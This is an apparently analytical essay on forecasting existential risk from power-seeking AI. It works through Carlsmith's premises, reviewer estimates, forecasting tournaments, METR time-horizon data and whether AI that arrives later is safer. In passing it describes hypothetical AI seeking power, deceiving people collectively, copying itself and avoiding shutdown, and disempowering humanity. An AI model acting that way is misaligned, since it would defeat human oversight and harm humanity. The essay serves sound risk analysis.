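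5.1% = 65% × 7.9%.

The total risk is proportional to the arrival probability. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures should put the risk at 7.9% if they are certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and at 0.8% if they think the chance is only 10%. Starting from Carlsmith's 65%, doubts about timing can shrink the estimate to almost nothing, but confidence can raise it by only about half. For a reader who starts at 10%, certainty would multiply the total by ten.

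Greater pessimism about premise 3 or premise 5 could raise Carlsmith's total more than any news about dates could. Becoming certain of either premise would more than double the total.

All this assumes that the other five probabilities stay the same as the arrival probability changes. The deadline can make that assumption false, even if AI that arrives earlier is no more dangerous. The disempowerment also has to happen by 2070, which leaves forty years if AI arrives in 2030 but only ten if it arrives in 2060. Evidence that AI is coming in 2030 should therefore raise the later probabilities too, even for someone whose arrival probability was already close to 100%.

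In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report that raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Raising the probability of arrival could not have been enough, because with the other five figures unchanged, even certain arrival would give a total of only 7.9%. In 2021 he had also said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all the premises, but adding two points to 7.9% gives only 9.9%. If we suppose that those two points grow in the same proportion as the rest, certain arrival brings the total to 11%. Passing 10% this way still requires the full two points and an arrival probability above 90%.

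It is much more likely that Carlsmith had become more worried about what happens after AI arrives. For instance, raising premise 3 to 60% and premise 5 to 55% gives 10.6% without changing the forecast of when AI arrives. An earlier expected date may have been one of his reasons for raising the later premises, as just explained, but the increase had to come from higher probabilities on those premises.

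### Do long chains give low totals?

Carlsmith's 5% might also be too low because he reached it by multiplying six probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's chance of winning the nomination came to about 2%, but he won it. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is evidently stronger than anyone thought, so he should get much better than even odds at the fourth.

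Carlsmith knew of this criticism and listed three ways his own chain might mislead. One is that people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, so they underestimate how connected the premises are. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each premise separately will give it a 50% chance, and will multiply these to get 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 36.5%. If premise 3 is true, control is probably hard, so the chance of premise 4 rises to 82%, and if both are true, the chance of premise 5 rises to 89%.

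Another worry is that the total depends on how many premises the author happens to list. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% for a premise can't get a total above 51% from three premises, 26% from six or 11% from ten, whatever the subject.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if some premise is false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy by accident a system that nobody found attractive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product as a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. Most of his examples leave the role of the arrival probability as it was, because people must still be able to build APS systems. But he also mentions systems that fall short of the APS definition and seek power anyway. If such systems carry a risk of their own,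 the formula needs a second term:

risk = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *c′*,

where *a* is the arrival probability, *c* is the risk if APS systems become feasible and *c′* is the risk if they do not. With *c′* at 1%, say, an arrival probability of 10% gives a total of 1.7% rather than 0.8%. Doubts about the date of APS systems then no longer bring the risk close to zero.

As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), unsafe ones that look attractive are much easier to build than safe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, so the shorter chain did not raise his estimate. He also wrote versions that ask how likely things are to go well, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He doubted that these exercises removed much bias, since he was already used to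 thinking in terms of the six premises. He would probably also have kept the new estimates consistent with the old one.

Soares used the three-premise version when he reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021). His total was far higher than Carlsmith's, and he suspected that even this was too low because he had not corrected properly for the multiple stage fallacy. He also left some probability for catastrophes in which one of the three premises fails in an unexpected way. More broadly, he objected that Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for humanity to lose control, when one could equally list things that must all happen for humanity to keep it.

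The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, made a similar complaint. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that does. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%. A reader who pictures a single careful company will easily miss how much the number of developers matters.

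Carlsmith agreed that the chance of reaching such a state is important, but thought that calculating the chance of a good future would have to include far too much else, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. He had already answered the general complaint about chains in the report, arguing that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to come true. Some events really do require many conditions, and a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

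I think that reply is correct but incomplete, and a chain of premises that ends in survival instead of disempowerment shows why. Suppose that humanity survives only if researchers learn to align AI, every major developer uses what they learned, and nobody later abandons it. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before, humanity has a 34% chance of surviving. Reluctance to assign premises probabilities near 100%, which lowered Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, raises the estimate here.

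The dispute is mainly about the conditional risk, but the arrival probability multiplies that risk whatever its value. Raising the arrival probability from 65% to 100% increases the total risk by about half. The total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% if the conditional risk were 7.9%, and from 32.5% to 50% if it were 50%. The arrival forecast therefore changes the total by more percentage points for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous.

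### Splitting the arrival probability itself

Carlsmith gave a single probability for arrival, whereas Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders divided it into ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy competition that asked for arguments about when AGI would arrive. The competition's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

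Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is already doing so at scale. Each probability is again conditional on the steps before it.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how, but progress is promising |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Many skills take people years of trial and feedback |
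| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks, but are improving |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | AGI may need anything from 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments will probably act once jobs feel unsafe |
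| AI does not cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI may itself advise people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, where most AI chips come from |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | One may come every 200 years, and half would cause too long a delay |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had tried to imagine the earlier steps succeeding when estimating the later ones. For example, they expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than the present one, but also to have a higher risk of war, because a country might attack if it saw that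 a rival was about to win everything.

These answers address only part of the objection. Some steps are so closely linked that it is hard to tell whether the figures fully account for the connection. If AGI can run for $25 an hour, it probably needs fewer chips than most people feared, which should make the need to expand chip production much less of an obstacle. The total is also very sensitive to the figures for each step, whose geometric mean is 58%. If that mean were 80%, the total would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%.

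The deadline also matters a lot for the five "derailment" steps, which together cut the total by more than 60%. Regulation, wars, pandemics and depressions usually delay a technology rather than prevent it forever, but a long enough delay counts as failure if AGI has to be in use by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the same framework makes transformative AGI "rather likely" by 2100, so their 0.4% estimate for 2043 is not a reason to dismiss worries about AI altogether.

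Their AGI is also a much more demanding target than Carlsmith's APS systems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count an AI that is as intelligent as a human, advises governments and writes best-selling books, but needs enormous computing resources. Such an AI might well be an APS system. They admit that cost hardly matters if the danger comes from a superintelligence that has to do something exceptional only once, such as designing a lethal virus. They chose their definition because they thought the judges were worried about AI that does ordinary work in bulk. So we can't replace Carlsmith's 65% with 0.4%. Doing so would make the risk about 1 in 3,000, but mainly because most of the requirements behind the 0.4%, such as cheap robots, don't belong in his first premise. It would also count some of the derailments twice, since regulation that stops people from deploying feasible AI already lowers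 Carlsmith's later figures.

Since 2023 the clearest progress has been on the first two steps, the algorithms and the learning. AI now does long and difficult software tasks. By 2025 Waymo was also carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, which weakens one of the paper's main warnings. The paper used self-driving cars to show that early progress can stall for decades, and doubted that AI would match human drivers in cost and quality even by 2043. Its point about learning has held up better. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction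 for research.

Treating those first two steps as certain raises the total only to 1.7%, because the other steps, including the $25 limit and the robots, still apply. If we also assume the $25 limit is met and leave out the robots, which an APS system does not need, the paper's figures for the other six steps give 17%. A reader can therefore get from under 1% to 17% without disputing the paper's estimates for chips, war or regulation.

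### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original chart showed the longest horizon doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that they found some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Most of the tasks involve software.

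Cotra, whose model was part of the basis for Carlsmith's 65%, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were long enough.

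METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

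People disagree more about what the trend means for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also tested models by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

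Other forecasters now expect highly capable AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For the 2027 forecast, they assume that nobody deliberately slows the work much, so they leave out the regulation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about. Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They take from it an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

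These disagreements matter little for Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Even if Naam is right that AI handles much shorter tasks in real companies than in METR's tests, it still has more than forty years to catch up. On this evidence, a 95% probability of arrival by 2070 seems reasonable to me. Combined with Carlsmith's other figures from 2021, that gives a risk of 7.5%. Raising the arrival probability to 100% would add only 0.4 percentage points.

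The success of AI on long tasks may also bear on premise 2, because Carlsmith was unsure whether people would need systems that plan. But even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the total would be 9.9%. Premises 3 to 5 concern whether such systems would seek power, whether developers would notice in time and whether people could regain control, and a time horizon does not measure any of these.

The new evidence makes far more difference to an argument with a nearer deadline. Suppose someone gave a 5% chance to the arrival of APS systems by 2030 and now gives it 50%. If the other figures stay the same, their estimate of the risk by 2030 rises tenfold. Raising the probability of arrival by 2070 from 65% to 95% increases the estimated risk by that date less than one and a half times. However, the other figures would have to be lower for 2030 than for 2070, because the AI would have only a few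 years to disempower anyone.

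## Do people who disagree about the risk disagree about the date?

Two people may give very different estimates of the risk from advanced AI because they disagree about how dangerous it would be, or only because one of them expects it to arrive later. If both have also stated the probability that it will arrive, dividing each person's risk estimate by their arrival probability gives the risk they expect if it does arrive. Comparing those results shows whether they disagree about the danger itself.

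### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people to comment on a draft of Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews. Carlsmith added two of them later, Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Several reviewers are philosophers, including Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Others work on AI safety. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

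The table's last column shows what each person's total would be if they had treated the arrival of APS systems by 2070 as certain and kept their other figures the same.

| Reviewer | Arrival by 2070 | Total risk by 2070 | Total if arrival were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
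| Joseph Carlsmith (for comparison) | 65% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 15% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Wallace's total is less than half of Carlsmith's, but only because Wallace expects APS systems later. If both were certain that people could build such systems by 2070, Wallace's estimate would be more than twice Carlsmith's. (Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Using Carlsmith's 95% would lower the 17% to 16%.)

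People can also agree on the total risk but disagree about the date. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but thinks they would be quite dangerous. The engineer is 90% sure they will be feasible by then, but expects early warnings to let people correct the systems before they do great damage. If both learned for certain that APS systems were coming by 2070, Wallace's estimate would rise tenfold and the engineer's would hardly change.

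Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both objected that Carlsmith expected AI too early. This explains only part of their disagreement with him, since their estimates of the risk would be 2.1% and 1.4% even if AI were certain to arrive. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI took off very suddenly or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He also thought systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. Garfinkel found it plausible that developers could easily select for AI that does not seek power.

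Lifland and Nanda gave the same arrival probability as Carlsmith, so their higher totals come from the other premises. Thorstad gave a higher arrival probability than Carlsmith. But he gave only a 0.1% chance to premise 3, that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and a 0.5% chance to premise 5, that power-seeking AI will go on to disempower humanity. Those two figures make his total so low that no forecast of when AI will arrive could change it much.

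The reviewers' arrival probabilities differ by about a factor of ten, and their totals differ by a factor of more than three million. If they all treated arrival as certain, the totals would still differ by a factor of about three million. Most of that difference comes from Thorstad and Anonymous 2. Among the other reviewers, the totals differ by a factor of about 190, which falls to 67 if arrival is certain. Dates therefore matter to the disagreements among these other reviewers, but much less than the later premises do.

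Some of the totals are not the product of the premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65% because he worried about the multiple stage fallacy and wanted to give some weight to the views of other pessimists. The 84% in the table is his stated total divided by his probability of arrival. Using the product instead would give 57%. Choosing his overall judgment over the product changes his total about as much as certainty about arrival would.

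A small, hand-picked group made these judgments in the early 2020s, and some of the reviewers have probably changed their minds. Nanda, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). His earlier figure of 9% covered every kind of existential catastrophe and had a 2070 deadline, so we can't tell from the two numbers whether he now thinks that AI is more dangerous, that it will arrive sooner, or neither.

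### Bringing the two sides together

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly worked separately, whereas *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to have people with opposing views work out together why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven "skeptics", who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

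Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The organizers asked them to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

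The skeptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence came partly from outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring.

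The groups barely disagreed about whether the technology would arrive by 2100. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's final risk forecast by its figure here gives a conditional risk of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it leaves the gap between the groups at a factor of about 170, the same as before the division. The skeptics thought it more likely that people would develop such AI without deploying it widely (20% against 4%), though that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

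However, the 2100 deadline may hide disagreement about dates within the century. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 2%. The groups also had very different expectations of how long powerful AI would take to become dominant after it arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

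The groups roughly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but disagreed by centuries about how soon its consequences would follow. Skeptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, much as self-driving cars had needed human help with unusual situations for years. They thought AI would gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones and businesses would take a long time to adopt it. One skeptic said that extinction in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would be a substantially different question.

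### A thousand years instead of a century

The organizers also asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included AI causing the human population to fall by half, or average well-being to drop below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median chance of at least one such outcome in each period.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
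| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The concerned group put almost all its probability before 2100, and the skeptics put most of theirs after it. Over the whole period to 3023, the two groups' forecasts are surprisingly similar, partly because the period is longer but mostly because the question covers more outcomes. The original question covered only extinction and a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's forecast for that was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3.

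Measured in percentage points rather than as a ratio, the gap between the groups was 20 for the original question, 27 for the wider outcomes before 2100, and 10 for the wider outcomes over a thousand years, so only the longer horizon narrowed it. The ratio is more useful for judging how far apart two models of the world are, while the difference in points is more useful for comparing expected harm.

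The groups gave similar totals but could still disagree about extinction over a thousand years. A skeptic's 30% could come mostly from wars, misuse or long periods of misery from which humanity recovered. The medians also make the groups look closer than they were, because at least three quarters of the concerned participants gave a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the median skeptic did.

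The cruxes are further evidence that the date of arrival was not the main dispute. If it had been, news of rapid progress should have been expected to bring the groups closer together. The best crux the participants found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Learning the answers to questions about AI's progress in coding and in solving new mathematical problems would leave such a pair very slightly further apart.

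Participants disagreed about what rapid progress would mean for the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimates of the risk, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

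A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, in which it had found the skeptics, has also produced newer evidence. Superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but the experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI's near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had since occurred. When both sides are wrong about dates in the same direction, correcting the dates need not bring their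 risk estimates closer together.

### With and without "within the next 100 years"

The adversarial collaboration changed the outcome and the time horizon together. The research group AI Impacts ran a cleaner test in its survey of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked similar people the same question but gave only some of them a time limit.

The 2023 edition, with 2,778 respondents, is the newest with published results. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts (2025) said the 2024 results were "coming soon", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still uses the 2023 figures for comparison.

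Each respondent saw one of three questions, assigned at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
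| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding the time limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. The answers varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points. The limit may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the mean by up to about a quarter.

The 100-year limit also barely reduced the disagreement among respondents. The standard deviation was 23 points without the limit and 22 with it. If people had disagreed mostly because some gave high answers for the next thousand years and others gave low answers for the next fifty, a fixed period should have reduced the spread more.

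One reason a deadline might change the answers so little is that many respondents in this survey expected advanced AI within a few decades. Those who also expected any disaster to follow soon after would put nearly all the risk within the next century, so "ever" and "within 100 years" are almost the same question for them. The concerned forecasters put only a few percentage points of risk after 2100 for the same reason.

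Respondents may also assume a time limit when the question doesn't give one. Few people have views about the year 2800, so someone asked about "future AI advances" may think only of the coming decades. If respondents had imagined a constant 5% risk in every century, they should have given 40% for a thousand years. The results show nothing close to that, but we can't tell whether respondents expected the risk to fall or never looked that far ahead.

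The median can also miss a small effect of the deadline, because people tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, and the typical answer can stay at 5%. Each person saw only one version of the question, so they didn't have to make their answers consistent across versions. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, had to divide their probability among periods, and they put more of it after 2100 than before.

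The third question asked about losing control of AI, which is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean. This shows that wording can make answers logically inconsistent, and the effect is large enough that it's hard to conclude much from the 1.8-point difference between the dated and undated questions. AI Impacts infers only that a 5% risk within 100 years implies at least a 5% risk for all time.

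### Which disagreements are about dates?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared the optimistic with the pessimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom in their values or their view of current facts.

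Forecasts include predictions about how AI will behave as well as dates, so we can't tell from this result how much of the disagreement is about timing. In one of the paper's examples, it is about both. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects defenses to improve along with the dangers, while Yampolskiy thinks no one can guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself. Either view could be right whether such a system arrived in 2035 or 2200, so settling the date would leave much of their dispute unresolved.

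Lack of knowledge might also explain the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central concepts of AI safety. But in the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups could summarize each other's arguments well and still disagreed.

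Of the people discussed here, Wallace disagrees most clearly about arrival. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel disagree with Carlsmith about both arrival and conditional risk, while Lifland, Nanda and Thorstad disagree with him almost entirely about conditional risk. The skeptics and the concerned forecasters are harder to place, because they agree about arrival by 2100 but not about how quickly AI would then gain power.

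How we classify that last disagreement depends on the deadline. Suppose two people both expect powerful AI in 2060, but one expects it to disempower humanity by 2065 and the other by 2400. If the deadline is 2100, they disagree completely about the conditional risk, but if it is 3000, they agree that disempowerment will happen and differ only about when. Some of the skeptics' disagreement with the concerned group is of this kind. But many skeptics expect AI to remain a tool, or expect people or other AI systems to keep it under control, and a later deadline would not lead them to forecast disempowerment.

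## Is AI that arrives later less dangerous?

Multiplying the arrival probability by a single conditional risk assumes that AI built in 2030 would be exactly as dangerous as AI built in 2065. If the danger changes over time, we need a separate figure for each period in which the AI might arrive:

total risk = Σ *p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*).

*p*(*t*) is the probability that dangerous AI arrives in period *t*, and *r*(*t*) is the risk that AI arriving then causes a catastrophe at any later time. Σ sums the products over all periods.

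Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. The table compares a case in which later arrival lowers the risk with one in which it raises the risk.

| Arrival | Probability | Risk (falling) | Contribution | Risk (rising) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 20% | 6% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Late | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.5% | | 15.5% |

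If AI that arrives later is less dangerous, the early period accounts for 63% of the total risk, even though the AI will probably arrive late. If AI that arrives later is more dangerous, the early period accounts for only about 10%.

News that AI is coming sooner also has opposite effects on the total risk in the two cases. If the chance of early arrival goes up from 30% to 40%, the total rises from 9.5% to 11% in the falling case but drops from 15.5% to 14% in the rising case. If we count only catastrophes from AI that arrives early, we see the risk in the rising case go up from 1.5% to 2% and can miss the drop in the total. The same news can therefore make a dated argument more probable and an undated one less probable.

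Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9% is best read as an average over all arrival dates before 2070. That average may change if probability shifts among those dates, for example if most of it moves from the 2060s to the 2030s.

The formula uses the risk in a world where AI happens to arrive late, which can differ from the risk if we deliberately delayed it. AI might arrive in 2065 because governments insisted on years of testing, or because a war destroyed the chip factories and drove the most careful developers out of business. Someone could reasonably think late AI will be safer on average and still oppose a particular way of delaying it.

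### Why the risk might fall

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks which arrival date for superintelligence would be safest. The main reason to prefer a later date is that researchers would have more time to learn how to align AI. The number of researchers may grow as the problem becomes more widely known, and their work may become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because they can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. More capable models may also understand instructions better. But researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, and each person may contribute less as the field grows. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, so the risk falls by about the same amount with each year of delay.

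A longer wait would also give governments time to pass laws and set up inspections, and give everyone experience with weaker systems. It might also allow time for genetic enhancement to make people more intelligent, a possibility McAleese considers. More intelligent people would speed up work on both AI and alignment, but alignment might benefit more, because it may take unusual foresight, while people could perhaps build superintelligence by trial and error.

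### Why it might rise

Computers keep getting cheaper while people wait to build superintelligence. McAleese calls an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI a "hardware overhang". When superintelligence first becomes possible, only a few rich companies or countries may be able to afford it. Ten years later many more could, including small companies with no safety team. It would then be harder for them all to agree on precautions and for inspectors to keep track of them. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer.

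The same spread of computing power supports Dung's second premise, that someone will build dangerous AI if humanity can. It may also make disaster more likely once the AI exists, because more developers could get it wrong. Suppose that today only one developer could build the AI, with a 20% chance of disaster. After twenty years of research, the chance is only 5% per developer, but ten developers build it, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one disaster has doubled, to about 40%.

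This calculation assumes that each developer adds to the danger regardless of what the others do. McAleese thinks the first aligned superintelligence could probably stop later misaligned ones from doing harm. If so, only the first developer matters, and a later date is worse only if that developer is likely to be less careful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could create an overhang. If governments stop companies from developing AI but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, and people will have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. A pause could also move work to less scrupulous developers or secret programmes, or from civilian companies to the military, which might be less open and do less competent alignment work.

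Competition can make AI more dangerous whenever it arrives. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. They say it would also increase the risk of war, partly because AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side might misjudge the other's strength. They do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it into a race.

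A government that believes AI is near, and that whoever builds it first could dominate the world, has a reason to hurry. A forecast that AI will arrive soon may therefore make it arrive sooner and increase the risk when it does. AI that arrived just as early because it was easy to build, without a race, might be considerably safer.

### What else could go wrong in the meantime

Even if waiting makes AI safer, humanity could suffer another catastrophe before the AI arrives. McAleese distinguishes a "state risk", such as the risk from asteroids, which builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from a "step risk", which comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If that transition goes well, the AI could help remove most of the other dangers, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed to them for longer.

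To compare these risks, McAleese needed an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be if someone built it immediately, in 2022. With no alignment work, the risk of an existential catastrophe might be 90% or more. Ord, in *The Precipice*, gives AI a 10% chance of causing one this century, but he assumes that people will make serious efforts to prevent it. McAleese chose 50%, between the two, and assumed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve. McAleese calls both figures very uncertain but thinks they need only be within a factor of ten of the truth, because the other risks vary so widely.

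Ord's estimates for state risks are very low. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, and natural pandemics and all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 each. These add up to roughly 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the yearly improvement that McAleese expects in AI safety. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese says, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without a significant build-up of risk. (At that rate, it would be about 3%.)

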